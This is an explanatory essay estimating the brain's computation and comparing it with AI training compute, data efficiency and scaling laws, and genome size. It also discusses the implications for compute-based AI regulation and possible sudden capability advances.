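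One FLOP per spike is enough if the only effect that matters is the amount the spike adds to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 includes extra FLOP for complications. One engineer, for example, allows 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds.

A brain model also has to compute when each neuron fires. A simple neuron model takes roughly 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A more realistic one, with equations for the flow of different ions, takes about a million per neuron, or 10^17 for the whole brain. So the total can reach the top of Carlsmith's range even if modeling the synapses takes little compute.

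Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10 per cent. But he says that neuroscientists have no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low figures.

### Could one neuron be as complicated as a deep network?

The best evidence for a much higher figure concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. In a 2021 paper, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, how a detailed computer simulation of one neuron from the cortex would respond to random inputs. They needed a network with seven layers. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

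Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for every millisecond it predicts. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, two million times his central estimate.

He gives several reasons to doubt that the brain needs this much. Beniaguev and colleagues expect that a smaller network could do the same job. Their network also predicts individual spikes very precisely, which may be unnecessary if the brain relies on average firing rates. More fundamentally, predicting something can take far more computation than the thing itself performs, as when forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest testing this directly by teaching a living neuron a task that their network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher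 who advised Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a neuron could learn this.

Dario Amodei, another adviser who now runs Anthropic, pointed out that dendrites form a tree, which limits how much they can compute. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and puts the sum through a more complicated function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs arrive on ten branches, each with its own function, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with a separate branch for every input, it would rise only about elevenfold. But this comparison assumes that the model processes every input at every moment, while Carlsmith's main estimate counts only spikes, which are rare. If a model had to update 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond, it could need 100 or 1,000 times his low figure.

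### The lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world. One of her estimates, the lifetime anchor, is the computation that a brain performs from birth to adulthood. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

She then multiplied by about 1,000, giving 10^27, because she expected computers to learn less efficiently than brains. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight and most of the rest to higher estimates, including some based on the genome and on the whole of evolution.

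Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, disputes both the factor and the weight. Cotra justified the factor partly on the grounds that human inventions usually take far more energy to make or run than their natural counterparts. Byrnes replies that converting synapses into FLOP already accounts for this. On his figures, a computer that performs 10^15 FLOP/s uses about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much power as a brain, so a further factor of 1,000 would count the same inefficiency twice.

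Cotra's other reason was that AI models need much more data than a person does, and the double-counting objection doesn't address this. A learner that needed a thousand childhoods of experience would use 10^27 FLOP whatever chips it ran on. Byrnes replies that a machine with the brain's algorithm would have the brain's sample efficiency. So the factor is mostly a guess about how good the algorithm will be. If researchers are assumed to find out how children learn, the factor should be close to 1.

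Cotra gave the anchor little weight partly because 10^24 FLOP cost only about $10 million in 2019. DeepMind had already used 10^23 FLOP on AlphaStar, its StarCraft program. She argued that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built such a system. Byrnes replies that no company could have done so because the necessary algorithm has not been discovered.

Companies have since gone far beyond the lifetime figure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 21 lifetimes. The largest training run for which Epoch AI has a figure, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 lifetimes and half of Cotra's higher total. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown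 fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued, the largest runs have also passed Cotra's higher total of 10^27 FLOP.

So a lack of computing power probably doesn't explain why current models need so much more data than children. Either their algorithms are worse than the brain's, as Byrnes believes, or the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain is much too low.

A machine could do a lifetime's computation in months. AlphaStar's training took 14 days, so at the same rate 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days, and the machine would get through 30 years of learning at nearly 80 times normal speed. This assumes that engineers can divide the work among many chips, and that the learner doesn't have to practise with a real robot, which can't run 80 times faster. A university could get enough hardware for this. According to Stanford's *Milestone*, a team there trained a brain-inspired network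 with 80 billion parameters on 192 H100s for a day, at 45 per cent of the chips' maximum speed. That is about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, so 10^24 would take the same chips between four and five months.

### Byrnes's gaming computer

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that much less hardware would be enough. He gives a 75 per cent chance that one PC with an RTX 4090, a top gaming graphics card of the time, could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumes that researchers already know the algorithm and have had about three years to make it more efficient. The card performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

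He thinks the brain has about 10^14 synapses. He doubts the higher figure of 10^15 because it seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from repeated rounding up. He prefers Carlsmith's lower firing rate and thinks one FLOP per spike is enough. This puts the brain at 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and he takes 10^14 as an upper bound.

Byrnes then argues that a program doesn't need to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. Similarly, 30 neurons that produce a steady rhythm might do no more than a single line of code that computes a sine wave. He also cites emulators of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console. A nearly perfect copy of its hardware strained a 3-gigahertz PC, while less exact emulators ran the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, about 120 times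 slower. He would divide the estimate for the brain by perhaps 100, but says he is "stating this without justification".

Lastly, he thinks an adult brain stores very little information for its size. He guesses that GPT-3 compresses to about 100 gigabytes and knows 100 times as much as a person about the things it was trained on, so a person's knowledge of those things would take about 1 gigabyte. If that kind of knowledge takes up a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes, or one bit for every 1,000 synapses. Storing 100 bits a second for 25 years gives the same total. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books.

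### How long would one graphics card take?

Training an AI to an adult level is harder than running it afterward. But Byrnes concludes that if one gaming computer can run such an AI, similar hardware could also train it from scratch, since a person needs only about 20 years of learning. In 2025 he repeated that he expected one gaming card to be enough for training. Training would take the total computation divided by 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

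| Assumption | Total for about 30 years of experience | Time on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron needs Beniaguev and colleagues' network | 2 × 10^30 FLOP | 760 million years |
| Cotra's estimate, including the factor of 1,000 | 10^27 | 380,000 years |
| Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 | 380 years |
| Byrnes's upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^23 | 38 years |
| The same, with a tenfold saving from running the algorithm directly | 10^22 | 3.8 years |
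| The same, with a hundredfold saving | 10^21 | Under 5 months |

The claim that a single card is enough depends on the hundredfold saving. Without it, training would take slightly longer than a person takes to grow up, even on Byrnes's low estimate of the brain's computation. Other adjustments matter less. If the card ran at 45 per cent of its maximum speed, training would take ten months instead of five. Less precise arithmetic could make the card up to ten times faster, and stopping training at the equivalent of age 15 would halve the time.

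Byrnes's examples show that hundredfold savings are possible, but they all involve machines or circuits whose purpose is already clear. Nobody can yet say what most of the cortex computes, so nobody knows whether it has a similar shortcut. Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected at least some tasks to use most of the brain's resources nearly optimally, which would leave little to save on those tasks. Byrnes thinks that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss one of the brain's efficient tricks and make up for it with brute force. He also allows three years for improvements, so the first machine of this kind would probably need far more than one card.

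### Memory, bandwidth and empty connections

A computer also has to store its numbers and move them to the processor. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written a lot about brains and AI hardware, objected in the comments on Byrnes's post that storing and moving the numbers would limit a graphics card long before arithmetic did.

The card reaches its top speed only on dense tables of numbers, in which every entry takes part in the calculation. Most neurons in the brain aren't connected to each other, so a dense table of their connections would consist mainly of zeros. Cannell estimates that it would need 10^15 entries to represent 10^14 synapses. Updating it 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's upper bound. Carlsmith leaves the work wasted on zeros out of his estimates and treats it as an engineering problem that new chips may solve.

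The other difficulty is reading the model's parameters from memory fast enough. An RTX 4090 can read about 10^12 bytes a second. A company that serves a language model to many people can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, but a single learner can't share reads this way. Cannell calculates that a model with 10^14 synapses would have to read about 10^14 bytes a second, which would take 100 cards. Storing the model at one byte per synapse would take 100 terabytes, or the memory of more than 4,000 cards with 24 gigabytes each.

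Byrnes replies that a program needs to store what the brain knows, not a copy of every synapse. The card could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, and people don't seem to search their whole memory with every thought. For example, you may not notice that a painting resembles an old drawing until a friend reminds you of the drawing. But a program at his revised limit of 100 gigabytes would no longer fit on the card, so it would have to keep most of its knowledge in slower storage.

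Cannell answers that compression increases computation, because a compact model has to use all its parameters for every answer, while a larger one can use only the few it needs. If so, the brain's extra synapses save it computation. Byrnes tested this by comparing the brain with GPT-3. The tenth of the cortex that he thinks does similar work would perform about 3 × 10^12 FLOP in the 0.3 seconds it might take to have a thought. He put one round of prediction and learning in GPT-3 at 3 × 10^11 FLOP, so the compact model seemed to need a tenth as much computation. But at six FLOP per parameter, a round with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters takes about 10^12 FLOP. That is about a third of the brain's figure, and the guesses behind the comparison are too rough for such a difference to support either side.

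A learner may also need more memory than the adult it becomes. Byrnes later accepted that it must track many unlikely ideas in case evidence builds up for one of them, and that an engineer can delete most of these after training. He thinks updating them would be rare enough not to cause much trouble. Even so, the extra memory weakens the single-card claim more for training than for running, because the estimate of 10 or 100 gigabytes covers what an adult knows, not the space a child needs to learn it.

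### Twenty to one or hundreds of millions to one

Estimates based on brains and on language models also give very different ratios of training computation to running computation. Byrnes points out that raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as having the engineer work for a year. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated that this ratio might be several hundred million for human-level AI.

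Current models fall in between. Training one on 4 × 10^13 tokens takes 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP per parameter. Running it for a year at 10 tokens a second takes about 6 × 10^8 FLOP per parameter, so training takes roughly 400,000 times as much compute as a year of use.

The ratio affects what happens just after a company trains the first human-level AI. If training took a year and the ratio is several hundred million, the company can use the same hardware to run hundreds of millions of copies for a year. If the ratio is 20, it can run only 20 copies, although many others can afford to train their own AI. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference. He mentions the suggestion that a human-sized brain could usefully go on learning for millions of years if people lived that long, but doubts that this explains most of it.

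### A sudden advance on existing chips

If the missing ingredient is an algorithm, its discovery could have large effects quickly, because the chips to run it already exist. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If a human-level AI needed 10^15 FLOP/s, those chips could run about 20 million of them. But if each one also needed 100 terabytes of fast memory, it would take up 1,250 H100s, and the chips could run only 16,000. The size of the overhang therefore depends as much on how much memory such an AI needs as on how many FLOP/s it needs.

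The discovery might not come from a leading company. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes discusses a "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superhuman within months or less, on very little hardware. The table of training times gives some support to the idea that a small team could afford to train a human-level system, but only if the learner needs about 10^24 FLOP or less. At 10^27 FLOP, the team would need one of the world's largest data centres.

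Training that takes little compute doesn't guarantee a sudden advance, either. In 2021 Byrnes guessed that it would take three to six years to turn rough academic code for a new kind of algorithm into well-tested software that runs on many chips. Deep learning took about seven years to get from its first breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019. Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, considers a very fast takeoff possible but unlikely.

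In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that reaching human-level AI sooner could make the transition slower and easier to coordinate, because the overhang of existing chips would be smaller. Byrnes replies that if a gaming computer is enough for human-level AI, it is already too late for this argument to matter much.

### Governing AI through computing power

Governments can regulate large training runs because these need many specialised chips, which are expensive and fairly easy to trace. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. EU regulators also use a threshold of 10^23 FLOP to identify general-purpose models, according to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions.

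| Computation needed for training | Hardware that could supply it | Position under the EU thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | One of the largest data centres | Above both |
| 10^24 | 192 H100s for four to five months | Above 10^23 but below 10^25 |
| 10^21 | One gaming card for about five months | Below both |

Thresholds like these are based on the assumption that dangerous abilities require a lot of computation. In the middle case, regulators could lower the upper threshold, though that would cover many more harmless models, or they could judge models by what they can do, as the Act also allows. In the last case, they would have almost nothing to monitor. Nvidia had sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, apparently mostly to people with gaming PCs.

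Byrnes doubts that responsible companies would use their AI well enough to defend against anything a hobbyist builds, even if they always have more hardware and so more capable AI. He compares this to governments' failure to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although they have far more resources than the laboratories that do it.

Even if training is very expensive, he expects someone to leak or steal a trained model eventually. Modifying the stolen model would take much less computation than training a new one, so limits on training runs would no longer be enough. The hardware needed to run the model would then determine how many people could misuse it. Millions of people could run it if it fits on a gaming card, but only organisations with a small data centre could if it needs 100 terabytes of fast memory.

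## Does learning from less data cost more computation?

With current methods, learning from less data usually takes more computation, and even unlimited computation saves only a modest amount of data. An infinitely large language model would need about a seventh as much text as one of the usual size. Repeating the text and combining many networks can cut the amount needed to about a fifth. Neither saving comes close to closing the gap with people, since a model that trains on 4 × 10^13 tokens gets about 200,000 times as much text as an adult has encountered. Yet the brain probably uses less computation in a lifetime than the largest training runs do, so a better algorithm might reduce both data and computation.

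### The Chinchilla law

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, fits a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and infinite text, because nobody can predict every word. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. A, B, α and β are constants.

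The formula is named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test its conclusions. Chinchilla was trained with as much computation as Gopher, an earlier 280-billion-parameter model, but on four times as much text. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the DeepMind paper. The published constants fitted these points badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early.

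| Constants | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before rounding | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Corrected | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The corrected constants imply that a model should have about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla, while the original constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds that the Chinchilla paper's practical advice is robust.

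### What would infinite parameters save?

Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D. A 1 per cent increase in N then requires a 1 per cent cut in D. This lowers the size term by about α per cent and raises the data term by about β per cent. At the best balance the two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

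If N becomes infinite, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow until it equals the old total without making the model any worse. Let D′ be the smaller amount of text that gives the same loss:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The text needed falls by a factor of 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones. If a model trained on 4 × 10^13 tokens had the best balance of size and text, an infinitely large one could match it with 5.6 × 10^12, which is still 28,000 times as many as an adult has encountered. Replacing the infinitely large model with one that has as many parameters as the brain has synapses, about 10^14, wouldn't change the calculation much, because its size term would already be below 0.01.

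The formula also implies that an infinitely large network trained on an adult's 2 × 10^8 words would do only as well as a network with 54 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens. The latter network is less than half the size of the smallest GPT-2.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel makes this argument with a saving of about a factor of 10. The gap he sees is far larger, so he concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

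His figure applies only to models with the best balance between size and amount of training text. Companies often train smaller models on much more text, because small models are cheaper to run. An infinitely large network could match an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens with only a 166th as much text, but that would still be about 450 times as much as an adult has encountered.

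### Are people on a different curve?

The law describes how well a model predicts text. Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even GPT-2 seems better than people at predicting the next token, although people are far better at almost everything else. So we can't use the law to estimate how much text a network would need to reason like an adult.

It also describes only one way of learning. The networks began with random parameters, and the formula treats every token as new. Another method could have different constants or follow a different formula. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, since the largest model in the original study had about 16 billion parameters.

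A learner that chooses its own data might improve much faster than this kind of formula allows. Gwern accepts that this could in theory explain the whole gap, but doubts that it does, because children often choose badly. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and Gwern himself spent weeks as a child making Mario jump into the first pit to hear the character's death sound.

Patel's argument is strong evidence that adding parameters to the usual method won't be enough. Researchers have to try other methods to find out how much those methods could save.

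### Repeating the text

The simplest way to get more out of a text is to train on it again. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes are almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that the benefit shrinks quickly, and eventually the network overfits, meaning it starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for it to the Chinchilla law:

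L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes, and P, δ, γ and κ are further constants. The penalty is zero for one pass. For more than one, it grows with the number of passes, and it grows without limit as the network gets larger.

Researchers can reduce the penalty by training with weight decay, which shrinks the network's parameters slightly at every step and so makes it harder for the network to memorise the text. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut the penalty's coefficient P by about 70 per cent. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports further gains from combining weight decay with hiding random parts of the input.

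### If computation were unlimited

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how good a model could get with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text, about as many as an adult has encountered. With the usual settings, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With the best weight decay, which for their largest networks was about 30 times the usual amount, performance kept improving as networks grew.

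They also trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Such a group, called an ensemble, can help because each network learns somewhat different patterns. Two networks with 300 million parameters each could do better than one with 600 million.

| Method | Lowest loss on 200 million tokens | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 | – |
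| Strong weight decay, infinitely large network | 3.43 | 2.3 times |
| The same, with infinitely many networks | 3.17 | 5.2 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations from networks that Kim and colleagues trained. Their best real ensemble, five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75. If each network went through the text 16 times, in line with their rule for ensembles, training took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. A single pass through the same text with a network sized by the Chinchilla law would take about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times less.

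With these methods, a model seems to need a fifth as much text, whether the amount is small or large. As the text grew, the part of the loss that more text can remove fell at about the same rate in all three rows, with an exponent of 0.23 or 0.24. To catch up with people by this route, researchers would need either a much larger saving or a loss that falls faster as text is added.

The results were better when the network had already been trained. Kim and colleagues gave a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters further training on mathematical text, which is closer to the position of an educated adult learning one more skill. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. But the model trained on the full text used the original settings, and better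 settings accounted for part of the ensemble's advantage.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) shows how to adjust the settings as computation increases. With 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe reached its best loss of 3.35 at 10^19 FLOP and got worse with more computation. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same text and computation, but increasing computation tenfold to 10^20 FLOP lowered the loss only to just under 3.20.

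### Making more text

A model can also write its own training text. In 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which finds pairs of documents on related subjects in the training text, trains a model to write one document of each pair from the other, and then uses this model to write new documents for the main training run. Repeating the original text teaches the network how words go together within a document, while the pairs also teach it how two people can write differently about the same idea.

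Yang and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. It worked better than repeating the original text, and gave up to about 60 per cent of the improvement in question answering that came from training on 20 times as much original text. The final training runs processed equal numbers of tokens, but finding the pairs and writing the new documents took extra computation.

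Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network on cellular automata, which contain no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change according to the same rule, each responding to its neighbours. Lee and colleagues created a large number of random rules and had the network predict how the grids would change. The network had to work out each rule from the earlier grids, and the researchers hoped this skill would help it learn language later.

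Preliminary training on 164 million tokens of cellular automata lowered a language model's perplexity by 5.7 per cent. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the model's loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Preliminary training on the automata also worked better than preliminary training on ten times as many tokens of web text, so the method appeared to save both data and computation.

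In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the experiments and got a similar improvement of 5.4 per cent. They then changed the range of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. This change alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0 per cent, and the advantage of the automata disappeared.

In further tests with better starting values, practice on automata still helped when the model had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of real text and the practice was added to its training on that text. With a billion tokens, it made no difference. When total computation was the same, automata never beat real text, even if the model had to read the same 100 million tokens several times. Networks also got worse at predicting automata as soon as they started training on real text. Cellular automata may therefore give a network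 a useful prior when text is very scarce, but they no longer look like a way to save computation.

### Using the same layers again

A larger network does more computation on each word, but it can also memorise more. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) separates these two effects. Its transformer passes each word through one layer repeatedly, rather than through a series of different layers as an ordinary transformer does, so it does more computation without needing more parameters.

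They trained it on the amounts of text used in BabyLM. The score is an average over tests of grammar, knowledge of what things are like, and guessing the last word of a passage.

| Text | Network | Passes | FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | Ordinary, 29 million parameters | 10 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 45.1 |
| | The same | 146 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 41.5 |
| | Recursive, 28 million parameters, layer used 16 times | 10 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 45.8 |
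| 100 million words | Ordinary, 1.2 billion parameters | 10 | 8.0 × 10^18 | 63.5 |
| | The same | 50 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 56.7 |
| | Recursive, 404 million parameters, layer used 24 times | 10 | 4.4 × 10^19 | 63.9 |

The recursive networks made better use of extra computation than the ordinary ones, but they needed 6 to 15 times as much to gain less than one point. The ordinary networks may also have been at a disadvantage, because Gülbahar and colleagues used the usual amount of weight decay, which Kim and colleagues had found far too low for repeated text. With more weight decay, the extra passes through the text might have done less harm. In a separate test of the recursive networks with 10 million words, scores rose up to 16 repetitions of the layer and then fell slightly.

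### Practising in imagination

A program that learns by acting can save data by practising inside a world model. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns the screen of an Atari game into a short description. Its world model predicts how each move would change that description and what reward would follow. Before every real move, the program tries a sample of moves in the model, drops the less promising ones and examines the rest more closely. Later it goes back to old situations and uses what it has learned since to work out what it should have done, so it can learn from the same few seconds of play many times.

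After about two hours of play per game, its median score was 1.29, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score. It got 62,000 points in Asterix, where the human score is 8,500. But on 9 of the 26 games people beat every learning program in the comparison:

- In Private Eye, Seaquest and Frostbite, rewards come long after the actions that earn them.
- In Alien, Amidar, Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, the player has to explore a maze.
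- Freeway requires patience, and BattleZone is the ninth.

A world model can only replay and recombine what the program has already found, so it doesn't help much if the program has never come across a reward. A person can guess from the pictures where a reward might be.

Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes thousands of decisions in a row, without playing the real game. It trained a world model on 2,500 hours of recorded human play, with notes of events that could serve as rewards, and then practised entirely inside that model. Earlier programs that imitated recorded players used 100 times as much data and did considerably worse.

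The world model still learned most of what it could learn about the effects of actions when the data included the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours of video. A child who watches other people for years and then tries things out is in a similar position. Even so, the video showed only Minecraft, and 2,500 hours is about five months of waking life.

Both programs needed less real experience because they did more computation with each piece of it. This is worthwhile for robots, because their real experience is slow and expensive to collect. It is less useful to a company whose AI agents practise writing software, because running a real program often takes less computation than using a large network to predict the result.

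### Could a huge network learn like a person?

Gwern suggests that a network far larger than today's, trained very aggressively on a small and varied set of texts, would learn to generalise as people do. If so, researchers have been looking at the wrong combination of network size and amount of data. Gwern considers the hypothesis unlikely to be true but extremely important if it is.

A small network that learns arithmetic from a limited set of examples soon memorises them, but gets nearly every new problem wrong. If training continues long enough, the network sometimes begins to solve new problems too, an effect called grokking. Memorising the examples requires precise parameters, which are repeatedly disturbed by weight decay, a technique that shrinks parameters during training. Eventually the network moves to a simpler solution, a real method of doing arithmetic, which weight decay disturbs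 less.

Gwern thinks ordinary language models stay with something like the memorised solution. Gwern proposes repeatedly raising the learning rate (the step size in training) very high and lowering it again, to "catapult" the network towards a better solution. Only an enormous network would have room to reach that solution without overfitting, so Gwern suggests at least 10 trillion parameters, perhaps 100 trillion, with about 100 million words of text.

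The network would look bad for most of its training and remember little of what it had read. Gwern sees a parallel with children, who develop in stages, say strange things and forget most of their early years.

The hypothesis could be tested cheaply on small problems:

- **Arithmetic.** Researchers would train networks of several sizes in the usual way and in Gwern's, and test them on only the hardest problems. The hypothesis predicts that the second group would improve faster with scale, even if it did worse on average. Researchers could then look inside the networks for a real method of arithmetic.
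- **Images.** A small network trained for a long time in this way should become much harder to fool with tiny changes to a picture, which ordinary networks find very difficult. Gwern says that few other theories predict this, and some of these experiments would need only one graphics card.

Kim and colleagues found that very large networks with strong weight decay did learn more from little text, which agrees with part of the idea. But their networks improved smoothly and needed no unusual learning rate. This is only weak evidence against Gwern's idea, because their largest network had 7 parameters per token and Gwern's would have several hundred thousand.

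Training a model with 100 trillion parameters on 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens, would also take surprisingly little computation. One pass through the data would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and even 100 passes would take less than training GPT-4 did.

### More computation per word, or more in total?

Most of these experiments suggest that learning from less data requires more computation. Ensembles, recursive transformers, synthetic text and world models all use more computation on each piece of data. Cellular automata seemed to be an exception until Stern and colleagues compared them with real text using equal amounts of computation.

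But the experiments also show that extra computation saves relatively little data. Kim and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many infinitely large networks would need only about five times less data. Even if people need only 10,000 times less text than a model, known methods of this kind can't make up the difference, however much computation they use. Either priors account for most of the difference, or the methods are missing something.

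Byrnes believes that a better algorithm would need less data and less computation, and there are small examples of this. With the same text and 10^19 FLOP, the recipe of Baron and colleagues got a better result than the earlier one. Stern and colleagues improved a model by 9 per cent just by choosing better starting values. ZWM learned far more about objects from the same children's videos than V-JEPA 2 did, because it had a better objective. These gains are all far too small, but they show that current methods still use more data and computation than they need.

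The brain is the best argument for a much larger saving. The lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP, divided among 2 × 10^8 words, comes to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per word, though the brain spends most of it on seeing, moving and everything else. Compare this with a language model that uses all of its 10^12 parameters for every token and trains on 4 × 10^13 tokens:

| | FLOP per word or token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
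| Brain, over thirty years | 5 × 10^15 | 10^24 |
| Language model | 6 × 10^12 | 2.4 × 10^26 |

The brain does about 800 times as much computation per word, but 240 times less in total. A child machine could therefore do a great deal of computation on every sentence and still take less to train than today's models. The figures don't include the computation that evolution needed to produce the brain's starting state. If that state is the main reason people learn so quickly, researchers would have to find it, and the search could take far more computation than the training.

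A large experiment would help decide between the two views. The biggest training runs by Kim, Baron and their colleagues used about 10^20 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the brain's lifetime total, on 100 million or 200 million tokens. A company could train a network on the same amount of text with 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. If the network suddenly began to generalise like a person, that would show that the earlier networks had lacked computation. If its progress levelled off where Kim and colleagues predict, more computation of the same kind would not help, and researchers would have good reason to look for a different algorithm or a better starting state.

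## How complicated is the program that evolution found?

Children inherit their starting state through a genome that holds at most about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list the connections in a human brain, so most of what they inherit must be rules for growing a brain and for learning. This makes it more plausible that people could write the child program. But even a short program can take a very long search to find. Evolution's success is weaker evidence that the search is easy than it seems, because we could not have existed to observe a failure.

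### What fits in 750 megabytes

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, so each letter carries two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters:

3 × 10^9 letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits = 750 megabytes

Only part of the genome concerns the brain. Marblestone told Patel that much of it is needed just to make cells work, and that people share many genes with yeast. He didn't know of a figure for the brain's share. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that natural selection preserves only about 8 per cent of the human genome. If the rest does little, about 60 megabytes specify the whole body.

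Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates how much space a list of the brain's connections would need. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, so specifying where one connection goes takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits. *Lost in translation*, a paper on differences between individual brains, allows only one bit per synapse, and even that adds up to far more than the genome can hold.

| What the genome would have to store | Size | Compared with 750 MB |
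|---|---|---|
| Which of a roundworm's 302 neurons connect to which | 11 KB | Fits easily |
| A thousand lines of computer code | About 50 KB | Fits easily |
| The parameters of the smallest GPT-2 | 250 MB | A third of the space |
| One bit for each of 10^14 human synapses | 12.5 TB | 17,000 times too large |
| The target of each of those synapses | 460 TB | 620,000 times too large |

The genome is therefore large enough to hold rules about which kinds of cells connect, how connections change with experience and what counts as a reward, but too small to hold the parameters of a trained network as large as the brain.

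This is Patel's reason for doubting that evolution accounts for people's sample efficiency, but 60 megabytes could still hold a lot of innate knowledge. A short rule can also produce a network of any size if the network is regular. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

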